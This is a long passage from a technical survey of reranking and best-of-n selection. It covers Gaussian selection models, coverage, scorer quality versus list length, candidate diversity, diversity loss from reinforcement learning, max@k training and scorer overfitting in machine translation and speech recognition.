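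The test may be somewhat unfair, because human translators choose less predictable words than a translation program does. Och and colleagues had seen this effect when they used a statistical parser as a feature. The parser gave an average log-probability of −154.9 to the human references and −147.2 to the system's own first choices, which were often ungrammatical. A scorer built on such probabilities can rank human translations low and still be useful for comparing machine translations with each other. But Och and colleagues also tested two of their syntactic models on machine output alone, comparing the baseline's first choice with the oracle candidate for each sentence in the part of the development data that the models could process. One model scored the oracle candidate higher 61% of the time. The other scored the baseline's first choice higher 52% of the time, so it did slightly worse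 than chance.

### A simple model of selection

A short calculation explains why the gain from longer lists shrinks and why a weak scorer captures so little of it. Suppose that the qualities of the candidates for one input follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The scorer's scores s are also normal, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation ρ with quality. The candidates are independent of each other. Then we can write the quality of a candidate as

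q = μ + σ · (ρ s + √(1 − ρ²) · e)

where e stands for everything about quality that the score misses. It has mean 0 and is independent of s. A program that picks the highest of n scores raises s, on average, from 0 to mₙ, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The choice doesn't depend on e, so the average of e stays at 0. The expected gain over a random candidate is therefore

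gain = ρ · σ · mₙ

Plant and animal breeders have long used this formula. Walsh's genetics lecture notes, *Short-Term Selection Response* (2020), give it as intensity times accuracy times spread. Accuracy is the correlation between what the breeder can measure and an animal's true breeding value. If that correlation is close to zero, the next generation hardly changes, however strictly breeders select.

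There is no simple exact formula for mₙ. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online guide to computing it, compares a dozen methods and tabulates accurate values up to n = 200, such as 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The simplest upper bound is √(2 log n), which shows how slowly the maximum grows but is much too high for short lists (2.15 for n = 10). In units of σ, the model predicts these gains for a weak scorer, a good one and the oracle:

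| n | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 | Oracle (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 2.59 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 3.08 | 3.85 |

The good scorer gains more from 10 candidates than the weak scorer does from 10,000. With the weak scorer, the gap between the oracle and the chosen candidate grows from 1.08 at n = 10 to 2.69 at n = 10,000, even though the scorer's accuracy stays the same. A growing gap is therefore not evidence that the scorer gets worse on longer lists.

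Real n-best lists fit the model only loosely. In the model, successive tenfold increases in list length add 1.54, 0.97, 0.73 and 0.61 to the oracle's gain, whereas the gains reported by Hasan and colleagues shrink more slowly at first. One likely reason is that an n-best list starts with the baseline's top-ranked candidate rather than a random one. That candidate is already better than average, and the next few are often near-duplicates of it.

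Best-of-n sampling comes closer to the assumptions because its draws are independent. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) drew up to 1,024 translations per sentence from Qwen2.5 language models of five sizes. They chose among them with KIWI22, a neural scorer that estimates translation quality without a reference, and judged the output by other measures so that selection would not inflate the results. With their 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, English–Chinese scores on XCOMET, a neural measure that agrees well with human judgements, rose from 73.6 with one candidate to 77.0 with 8 and 79.1 with 1,024.

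Under the Gaussian model, 8 candidates should bring 44% of the gain from 1,024. Here they brought 61%, and the share ranged from 56% to 89% across the four model sizes and three neural measures that Tan and colleagues report for this language pair. Real gains therefore level off faster than the Gaussian model predicts. This would happen if the scorer's correlation with quality were lower among the top-scoring candidates than in general. The Gaussian model cannot represent that possibility, or a fall in true quality at large n.

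Unlike the neural measures, BLEU peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly, averaged over six pairs of widely used languages. Human ratings agreed with the neural measures. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English–Japanese passages for each model size. When Tan and colleagues increased the number of candidates from one to 1,024, the average rating rose from 44.7 to 67.4 for the 7B model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the 72B model. The human reference translations got 73.5. The sample is small, which may be why the 3B model rated slightly above the 7B model with one candidate, but the gains are too large to put down to chance alone.

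These gains are also much larger than those of 2007, but the single candidate in this experiment was a random draw, while rerankers started from the baseline's best guess. Part of the gain therefore only makes up for the randomness of sampling.

A separate judging measure helps only if it catches errors that the scorer misses. In English–Icelandic translation, the models often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, BLEU fell for all but the largest model, but the neural judging measures kept rising because they missed the same errors as the scorer.

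### Coverage when a language model tries many times

For mathematics problems and programming tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong, the oracle score is called coverage. It is the probability that at least one of n answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and for a whole test set one averages this over the problems. The average hides large differences between problems, as Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows with published answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It solves a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give a coverage of 96%. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. More tries eventually reach most of these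 too. With thousands of answers per problem, coverage climbs to 98%.

A user still gets only one answer. When a program picked the most common answer for each problem, accuracy stayed near 43% however many answers it had to choose from. If the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, drawing more answers makes the program more likely to pick it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answers the "identifiability gap".

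The gap also appears outside mathematics. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models that are given a screenshot and return the coordinates to click. Choosing the best of 8 attempts would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 points over the model's single most probable output. Choosing the attempt closest to all the others changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points; the correct point was often among the attempts but seldom near the middle of them.

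Coverage can overstate what is available, much as the oracle BLEU did. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing reaches 99% coverage after 16 tries. High coverage is informative only when a correct answer is hard to reach by chance, as with a problem that has a long numerical answer or a program that has to pass many tests.

### Choosing n for each request

Each further candidate takes about the same compute but brings a smaller gain, so drawing more eventually stops being worthwhile. This point differs between requests. A simple factual question may need one answer, while a hard problem may still benefit from the hundredth. Several recent methods therefore draw answers one by one or in batches and stop once the best reward so far passes a threshold.

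Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, also take waiting time into account. Drawing answers one at a time saves the most computation, but the user has to wait for each in turn, so their method uses at most two batches. They first replace each reward by its rank u, the share of the model's answers to the same request that would score lower. This makes rewards comparable across requests. The rank of a random answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the best of N answers has an average rank of N/(N + 1). If the best answer in the first batch has rank u, then N further answers raise the best rank on average by

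N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

Ten more answers add 0.038 when u = 0.90, but only 0.0005 when u = 0.99. The program subtracts a penalty for each answer and each second of waiting from this gain, and draws a second batch only if the result is positive for some batch size. It predicts the waiting time from how long the first batch took, since a busy server is likely to stay busy for a few more seconds.

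Jacobson and colleagues simulated this with 24 combinations of language model, reward model and set of requests, comparing the computation and waiting time needed to match the reward from a fixed n of 40. When waiting time was not counted, the method used 10% less computation. It would have used 25% less if the exact rank of the best answer were known rather than estimated from the first batch. When waiting time was counted, the combined saving ranged from nothing, when large batches took no longer than small ones, to 28%, when the time grew in proportion to the batch and waiting was weighted heavily. All these figures hold the answers' rank under the scorer constant, so whether people would find the answers equally good depends on the scorer.

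Iyengar chooses n by the accuracy of the answer the user gets. The method needs a small pilot set of tasks with known solutions on which the language model and the scorer have already run. It uses these to estimate how often each is right and how strongly their errors are correlated, then predicts the accuracy of each way of using the budget. On new tasks, its plans came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

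The best way to use a scorer depends on the length of the list. In one of the tests, a software agent tried to fix reported bugs, and a language model estimated how likely each fix was to be correct. With a single attempt, rejecting every fix with an estimate below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the program threw away some correct fixes and had nothing to replace them with. The planner used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more.

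### A better scorer or a longer list

In the Gaussian model, whether a better scorer or a longer list helps more depends on how good the scorer is and how long the list already is. The wide gap between the oracle and the chosen candidate suggests that a better scorer would help more, as Hasan and colleagues concluded for translation. In the model, this is true when the scorer is weak and the list is long. With ρ = 0.3 and 1,000 candidates, making the list ten times as long raises the gain by 19%, and so does raising ρ from 0.30 to 0.36. But with ρ = 0.8 and only 10 candidates, a perfect scorer would raise the gain from 1.23 to 1.54, while adding 90 candidates would raise it to 2.01 with the same scorer.

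The same reversal occurs for answers that are right or wrong. Suppose that a checker accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the program returns one of the accepted answers at random. Write a = τp for the probability that an answer is correct and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) for the probability that it is accepted at all. Iyengar shows that the program then returns a correct answer with probability

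(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The first is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It does not depend on n, so it sets a ceiling. In an invented example, the language model is right 20% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers:

| n | Coverage | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers |
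|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 52% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 80% |
| 64 | 100% | 69% | 82% |

At n = 4, halving the checker's error rate on wrong answers adds about 3 points, while doubling the number of answers to 8 adds 15. At n = 16, the same improvement to the checker adds 12 points, while generating more answers adds less than one point.

In practice both improvements take more computation. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared them using equal amounts of computation. Their scorer was a language model that wrote out a check of each solution and ended with "yes" or "no", and they averaged the verdicts of up to 32 checks per solution. With the same number of solutions to MATH problems, the scorer was more accurate than a vote, which takes the most common answer, and it matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions.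 But each check could be twice as long as a solution, so checking one solution 32 times took as much computation as generating 64 more. When they included the checks, the scorer needed 8 times as much computation as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to improve on the vote's best result by 3.8%.

The vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and checking was a better use of compute only beyond that point. Checking helped most on hard problems, with relative improvements of up to 30%. Even when checking was worthwhile, Singhi and colleagues found it best to increase the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution. In one of their fits, the best use of 100 times as much compute is to generate about 14 times as many solutions and run 6 times as many checks on each.

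More checking does not always give a better scorer either. Iyengar tested committees of language models as judges. On a set of MATH problems, a single judge accepted 93% of correct answers but also 51% of wrong ones. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the final accuracy by no more than 0.3 points, because most judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. Nine judgements added 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64, so the better scorer helped more with the longer list, as in the example.

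For a reward model, the most direct improvement is more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the useful length of the list. In their mathematical model, answers again have independent, normally distributed qualities, and the scorer knows only the results of M comparisons between pairs of answers. They proved that the expected gain is at most

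σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. K is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection moves the distribution of returned answers from the language model's own. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes, citing earlier proofs, that K is at most log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n sampling. With n = 100 and plenty of data, the bound is 2.69σ, slightly above the exact 2.51σ for a perfect scorer. With little data, the second term is smaller, so lengthening the list stops raising the bound. Both terms are logarithms, so the longest list worth using grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

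To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, used each to choose among up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest true gain each reached at any n. For the smallest model, this peak closely followed a curve in √(log M) (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). A curve in log M fitted nearly as well (0.990), but a straight line in M fitted much worse (0.571).

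So collecting more comparisons to improve the scorer brings diminishing returns, as drawing more candidates does. When M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. A human judgement also usually costs far more than another sampled answer.

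## How much the candidates differ

Researchers measure the diversity of candidates in three ways. They count the distinct strings, calculate the average distance between strings (for example, from the words that two candidates share), or calculate the spread in quality, usually as a standard deviation. A scorer can improve on a random choice only if the candidates differ in quality.

Suppose a correct translation is "The meeting is at three o'clock." Removing the full stop gives a new string of almost the same quality. "We meet at three" shares few words with the first translation but is just as good. "The meeting is at five o'clock" differs from the first translation by one word and is wrong. A list of a hundred good paraphrases would contain many very different strings, but even a perfect scorer could not improve the translation by choosing among them.

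A short list of varied candidates can therefore be more useful than a long list of similar ones. Suppose one list has ten near-copies with qualities of 58, 59, 59, 60, 60, 60, 60, 61, 61 and 62 out of 100, and another has three distinct candidates with qualities of 45, 60 and 75. Both lists average 60. A perfect scorer gets 62 from the first list and 75 from the second. A mediocre scorer that picks the best of the three half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, still averages 63.75.

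The Gaussian model of selection gives a more general version of this comparison. With independent candidates, the expected gain was ρσmₙ, where ρ is the scorer's correlation with quality, σ is the spread in quality and mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Candidates that share most of their words also share much of their quality, and no choice among them can change the shared part. If the qualities of any two candidates in a list have correlation r, the gain becomes

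gain = ρ · σ · √(1 − r) · mₙ

where ρ now refers to candidates in the same list. Since m₁₀ is 1.54 and m₃ is 0.85, ten candidates with r = 0.7 offer about as much as three independent ones. With r = 0.9, a perfect scorer gains 0.49σ from the ten and 0.85σ from the three.

### Search results and random samples

A search for the most probable outputs tends to return small variations on a single output. If the best translation has ten places where a second wording is almost as probable, those choices alone give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, enough to fill a list of 1,000 before the search reaches a translation with a different structure. Gimpel, Batra and colleagues noted in *A Systematic Exploration of Diversity in Machine Translation* (2013) that many candidates on such lists differ only by a punctuation mark or a word ending.

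Phrase-based translation systems also produce exact duplicates, which take up much of an unfiltered list. Hasan and colleagues therefore generated 100 paths for every distinct translation they wanted. When Gimpel and colleagues kept only the first 200 distinct translations from lists of 1,000, the oracle BLEU fell from 59.8% to 59.6% for Arabic–English and stayed at 46.4% for Chinese–English.

Independent samples from a language model can repeat too. If the model gives an answer with probability q, n samples contain nq copies of it on average, so a short factual answer with q = 0.9 makes up 90% of the samples on average. Long answers seldom repeat word for word, but they often reach the same result. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, drew 16 solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, for 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school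 mathematics competition. On average, the 16 solutions to a problem had 15.6 distinct openings but only 9.4 distinct final answers.

Developers can make samples more varied by raising the temperature, T. The program raises each possible next token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. With T = 0.5, they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

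A higher temperature usually lowers the average quality, because the model more often picks tokens to which it assigns low probability. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the scorer. Suppose that a higher temperature lowers the average by 2 points and raises the standard deviation from 10 to 13 points. With ten samples, the extra spread adds 3.7 points for a scorer with ρ = 0.8, which more than offsets the loss. For a scorer with ρ = 0.3, it adds only 1.4 points, so the selected output gets worse.

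### Remedies in machine translation

Translation researchers tried to get more variety without giving up much quality. In *Better N-best Translations through Generative n-gram Language Models*, Chen, Federico and Cettolo (2007) made new candidates from pieces of the old ones. Their program collected every four-word sequence in an n-best list. It then took the opening words of an existing candidate and added one word at a time, using sequences whose first three words matched the last three words of the string so far. It discarded strings that were too long or too short for the Chinese sentence, and those whose word sequences were rare in the list. The new strings could correct mistakes. In one sentence, the system's first choice had unemployment rising "to 10.1 percent from 10.3 percent", while a new string had it rising from 10.1 to 10.3 percent, as in the reference translation.

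On a test set from 2005, reranking the system's 5,000 best translations raised BLEU from 31.9% to 32.2%. Replacing the last 2,000 with new strings raised it to 32.5%, and 160 of the 1,082 chosen translations were new strings. Adding 5,000 new strings to the original 5,000 gave 32.7%. BLEU improved even though the scorer had less information about the new strings. They had no scores from the translation system, so the researchers gave them the average score of the original candidates and partly made up for the missing detail with two of the system's language models. The NIST score, a related measure of translation quality, did not improve.

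Recombination can only use words that one system has already produced, so pooling candidates from several systems is appealing. In *Combination of Machine Translation Systems via Hypothesis Selection from Combined N-Best Lists*, Hildebrand and Vogel (2008) pooled the 50 best translations from each of six Chinese–English systems from three research groups. They reranked the pooled translations together, adding one system at a time.

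| System added to the pool | Its own BLEU, % | BLEU after reranking the pool, % |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31.45 | 31.76 |
| B | 31.28 | 32.86 |
| C | 31.25 | 33.32 |
| D | 31.04 | 33.51 |
| E | 30.36 | 33.72 |
| F | 26.00 | 33.63 |

Adding candidates from system B, which was slightly worse than A, raised BLEU by 1.1 points, whereas reranking A's list alone had raised it by only 0.3. Even E, the second-weakest system, helped a little. Hildebrand and Vogel caution that a reader would struggle to notice an improvement of about two BLEU points.

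Longer lists from the same systems did not help. The best length was between 25 and 100 candidates per system, probably because the lower ranks contained more and more bad translations. The scorer did not use the systems' own scores, which are not comparable across systems, so a short list was also an indirect way of using each system's ranking. Hildebrand and Vogel kept duplicates from different systems because some of their features measured agreement among the candidates.

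Gimpel and colleagues instead changed the search of a single system. The first candidate y₁ is the system's usual best translation. Each later candidate is the translation y with the highest value of

s(y) − λ · (number of n-word sequences that y shares with y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

where s(y) is the system's score and λ sets the penalty for repetition. (If a sequence occurs more than once, every matching pair counts.) The penalty has the same form as an n-gram language model, so existing translation programs could use it without any change to the search. But each candidate needs a new search. To get 1,000 candidates, the researchers ran 20 searches and took the 50 best translations from each. The oracle score of these lists was highest with sequences of six or seven words, so it seems best to avoid repeating long stretches but to allow the same short phrases.

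| BLEU on the test set, % | Arabic–English | Chinese–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's first choice | 50.1 | 36.9 | 21.8 |
| Oracle, 20 best | 54.0 | 40.3 | 24.7 |
| Oracle, 20 diverse | 58.5 | 46.4 | 28.6 |
| Oracle, 1,000 best | 59.8 | 46.4 | 29.8 |
| Oracle, 20 diverse × 50 best | 63.2 | 50.6 | 31.6 |
| Reranked, ordinary list | 51.2 | 37.3 | 22.2 |
| Reranked, 20 diverse × 50 best | 51.8 | 37.4 | 22.3 |

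For Chinese, 20 diverse candidates had the same oracle score as the 1,000 most probable ones. With 1,000 candidates, diversity raised the oracle score by 1.8 to 4.2 points, but it raised the score of the reranked translations by only 0.1 to 0.6.

Variety can also hurt translation quality when the system's first choice is already good, since a search for something different will usually find something worse. In a separate experiment, Gimpel and colleagues used a program that builds a new translation from parts of several candidates. With 15 diverse candidates, BLEU rose from 15.2% to 17.7% on the quarter of Chinese sentences that the system had translated worst, and fell from 57.5% to 56.9% on the quarter that it had translated best.

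### Training that makes answers more alike

Language models' answers tend to become less varied as developers improve the models. One cause is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual way to train models on mathematics and programming. This method samples several answers to each problem, checks them automatically and adjusts the model to make the correct ones more probable. Correct answers that are already probable appear in the samples more often, so training reinforces them more often, while rarer approaches lose probability.

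This can improve a single answer but make the best of many worse. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate of a single answer rises from 26% to 45%. But with 256 answers per problem, average coverage (the chance that at least one is correct) falls from almost 100% to 61%, because 256 answers to the harder problem now include a correct one only 23% of the time.

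Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. With one answer per problem, the trained models did better, but with tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model's coverage at 128 answers was about 9% higher before training than after. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 hard problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning.

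Later experiments reported smaller losses. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, and Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed a mathematics model through 20 passes over its training problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, includes a similar comparison.

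| | Correct with one answer | Coverage with many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% (256 answers) |
| Bagirov and colleagues | 21.1% → 25.7% | 54.1% → 51.6% (128 answers) |
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues, passes 5 to 20 | 37.3% → 37.7% | 75.2% → 70.6% (256 answers) |
| *What Broke & Why* | up 2.1 points | 66.7% → 63.3% (64 answers) |

The loss matters only to someone who draws very many answers. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model still led with 128 answers, 57.1% to 52.5%. In *What Broke & Why*, the trained model led by about 4.8 points with 4 to 16 answers.

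In the third row, coverage fell by 4.6 points while single answers hardly improved, which suggests that part of the loss is avoidable. The training program drew eight answers per problem. If the model gets one of the eight right, its success rate is around 1/8, and its coverage with 256 answers is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem cannot raise coverage further, but it can still make the answers more alike. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight, coverage with 256 answers on difficult test sets rose above the original model's.

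Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8 as well as their usual 0.6, but changing the temperature did not repair the loss. Combining the original and trained models worked better. The program used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, at about 4% of positions, and sampled from the original model elsewhere. The combination was right 19.0% of the time with one answer, nearly as often as the trained model, and its coverage with 256 answers was 67.5%. Combining the models can therefore keep most of the improvement in single answers without losing so much variety, although running both at every step takes more computation.

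Training a model to imitate other models' solutions can reduce variety more than reinforcement learning does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per request on 15 tasks and estimated how many clearly different meanings they contained. The average fell from about 3.4 for the original model to 1.8 for the finished ones. The version trained to reason at length lost 62% of its variety in meaning when it learned to imitate solutions from two other models, and regained 4% during reinforcement learning. Models that had only reinforcement learning kept 93%.

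On story-writing requests, the average distance in meaning between the reasoning model's stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting different words would have hidden this loss, because a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Some of the lost variety had no value, as when a model that used to give eight different wrong answers now gives the right one. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct answers. Less than 10% of the loss remained on a set of programming tasks, around 60% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. On the same programming tasks, the reasoning model scored 87.7% with one answer, while another finished version scored 81.2%. With 16 answers, the reasoning model scored 95.7% and the other version 98.2%.

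Best-of-n sampling with a reward model often starts from a language model already trained on human preferences, and this training also reduces the variety of its outputs. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies that found this effect in wording, sentence structure, meaning and ideas. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), answers grew steadily more alike in meaning and style during reinforcement learning.

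### Training for the best of k answers

If a program is going to draw k answers and keep the best, developers can train the model for that purpose. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of one answer, E[r(x, y)]. Bagirov and colleagues maximize

max@k = E[max(r(x, y₁), …, r(x, yₖ))]

the average reward of the best of k answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the coverage with k answers. For programs, they used the share of tests that the program passes.

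The two objectives can favour different behaviour. Suppose a cautious approach to a programming problem always passes 60% of the tests, while a risky one passes all of them 30% of the time and none otherwise. Ordinary training favours the cautious approach, which averages 0.6 against 0.3 for the risky one. With k = 8, the best of eight risky answers averages 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94, while the best of eight cautious answers still scores 0.6, so max@k training favours the risky approach.

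To train for this objective, the program draws n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and considers every possible group of k among them. Each answer i gets a new reward:

r̃ᵢ = (sum of the best rewards in all groups that contain i) / (number of all groups)

Four answers that pass 0%, 20%, 30% and 100% of the tests form six pairs when k = 2. The worst answer belongs to three of them, whose best rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 1, so its new reward is 1.5/6 = 0.25. The others get 0.25, 0.27 and 0.50. The three weaker answers now have almost equal rewards, so training does little to make one of them more likely than another. In practice, the program sorts the answers and counts the groups with a formula instead of listing them.

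Earlier researchers had derived this rule for fresh samples. Bagirov and colleagues extended it to answers from a slightly older version of the model, which common training methods reuse to save computation. The exact correction would take far too long to compute, so they used an approximation that works if the model has changed little since generating the answers. They trained on 2,490 problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and tested on other CodeContests problems and a second collection, LiveCodeBench. The table gives the average share of tests that the best answer passed.

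| Training | CodeContests, 1 answer | CodeContests, 128 answers | LiveCodeBench, 1 answer | LiveCodeBench, 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.7% | 71.0% | 26.6% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary, one pass | 40.1% | 70.1% | 34.3% | 60.8% |
| Ordinary, four passes | 40.4% | 70.3% | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| max@k, one pass | 37.0% | 71.8% | 33.8% | 61.6% |

After one pass over the training problems, max@k training was better than ordinary training by 1.7 and 0.8 points with 128 answers, but worse by 3.1 and 0.5 points with one answer. On LiveCodeBench, four passes of ordinary training did better than one pass of max@k training, even with 128 answers. Max@k training had a larger advantage on a set of basic Python tasks, where the best of 128 answers passed 71.0% of the tests. This compares with 61.9% for the original model and 67.3% for the best of four other methods that also train for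 the best of several answers.

### Whether the scorer can recognise the better candidate

All these figures for the best of 128 answers are oracle scores, because the same tests that measure quality also pick the best answer. A reward model makes mistakes, and a mistake can lower quality more when the candidates are more varied. In the example with qualities of 45, 60 and 75, a scorer that picks the worst candidate half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time averages 56.25. With the ten near-copies, it could never do worse than 58. A serious objection to making lists more varied is that it helps only if the scorer can tell good unusual candidates from bad ones.

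The pooling experiment supports the objection. When Hildebrand and Vogel scored the pool with language models alone, BLEU was 31.17%, slightly below the 31.45% of the best single system. Adding word-translation tables lowered it to 30.97%. With all 23 features, it reached 33.72%. The most helpful addition was a set of features that favour candidates whose phrases also occur in many others. Adding only these to the language models raised BLEU to 33.58%. So this scorer gained from variety without having to recognise outliers. It ranked typical candidates higher, and these were probably more reliable in a pool from several systems, because different systems make different mistakes.

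People can also find variety distracting. Gimpel and colleagues showed English speakers three machine translations of a sentence, without the original, and asked them to write one fluent version. Other people then compared the results with a reference translation. These judges tended to prefer versions written from diverse translations when the system's first choice was poor, with a BLEU score below about 35%, and versions written from the ordinary n-best list when it was good.

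A scorer's training data also affect how well it ranks diverse candidates. Gimpel and colleagues trained one Arabic–English reranker on ordinary lists and another on diverse lists, then tested each on both kinds.

| BLEU on the test set, % | Choosing from ordinary lists | Choosing from diverse lists |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary lists | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| Trained on diverse lists | 51.7 | 51.8 |

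The reranker trained on ordinary lists did worse on diverse lists, even though they contained better candidates. Gimpel and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to the narrow range of translations in ordinary lists. The reranker trained on diverse lists did almost equally well on both kinds, so 0.5 of the 0.6 points gained from diversity came from the training data and 0.1 from the candidates at test time. This means a developer could run the 20 searches per sentence only during training and use fast ordinary lists afterwards.

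## When a scorer overfits its training data

A scorer may do well on its training data and badly in use for two reasons. Its weights may fit chance patterns in a small data set, such as a phrase that happens to occur only in good translations there. Or the candidates it was trained on may differ systematically from those it scores later. Only the first problem is overfitting in the strict sense, and more data of the same kind helps only with that one.

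### Few sentences, many features

The 2003 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University, where Och and colleagues built their translation reranker, ran into the limits of a small development set. The weights for reranking had to come from 993 development sentences, only about 25,000 words in all. The team wrote more than 450 features and tested each of them together with the six baseline features. They then built a combination step by step, always adding the feature that raised BLEU most. As Shen and colleagues report, BLEU stopped improving after about a dozen features, at 32.9%. (The workshop's final report, also by Och and colleagues, puts the best result at 33.2%.)

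Och and colleagues thought that minimum error rate training overfitted when there were many features. The method moves the weights to whichever interval has the highest BLEU, even if that interval is narrow and scores highest only because of a handful of sentences. Each new feature adds another direction to search for such intervals. They suggested using a larger development set or a different training criterion. They also listed the limit of 1,000 candidates and the weakness of BLEU as a measure of grammar as possible causes, and the experiments do not separate these from overfitting.

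Choosing features can also lead to overfitting, because the largest of 450 measured gains is partly due to luck. If all 450 features were useless and each changed the measured BLEU by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best feature would still seem to gain 0.3 points, by the same calculation as for the best of n candidates. The word-translation table gained 0.9 points, but no other individual feature that the team reported gained more than 0.4.

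Shen and colleagues saw signs of overfitting with only the six baseline features. Their ordinal regression algorithm reached 31.4%, slightly below the baseline system's 31.6%, and the learning curve showed that it had trained too long on the development data. They also tried adding 50 features that had each scored at least 31.7% individually. The confidence interval was ±0.9 points, so most of these features could have been useless. On this larger set, the splitting algorithm converged very slowly, and ordinal regression had not converged after 10,000 iterations. The algorithms had not yet fit even the development data, which is a different problem from overfitting.

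Shen and colleagues found that on the smaller feature sets, where both algorithms converged, BLEU on the test data rose when the loss on the development data fell, and vice versa. This can only be a rough rule, because the run that trained too long used one of these sets.

### Millions of features in speech recognition

The number of features alone is a poor guide to the risk of overfitting. The largest scorer that worked well at the translation workshop had about 50 sentences for each weight. The speech scorer that Roark and colleagues trained in 2004 had only about one utterance for every five weights, with 276,726 utterances and 1.4 million n-gram weights. Yet its gains carried over almost completely to new data.

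The best evidence for this comes from *Discriminative Language Modeling with Conditional Random Fields and the Perceptron Algorithm* (2004), by Roark, Saraclar and colleagues, who used "conditional random field" to mean their regularized likelihood method. Their total gain was 1.8 points on the 2002 test set, which they used for development, and 1.7 points on a separate set from 2003. By comparison, the translation reranker of Hasan and colleagues kept only about a third of its development gain on test data.

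Using many more n-grams did little harm:

| N-grams with a weight | Iterations to convergence | Word error rate, 2002 set | Word error rate, 2003 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | | 39.2% | 38.2% |
| 1.4 million, chosen by the perceptron | 769 | 37.4% | 36.5% |
| 1.5 million, mostly chosen by expected frequency | 1,679 | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| 12 million, with a much lower threshold | 2,714 | 37.6% | 36.5% |

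The penalty on large weights was critical to these results. Take an n-gram that occurs once in the best transcript of a single utterance and nowhere else. Without a penalty, a larger weight always makes that transcript more probable, so the weight grows without limit, although the n-gram may be there by chance. With the penalty, the weight w settles where

1 − p = w/σ²

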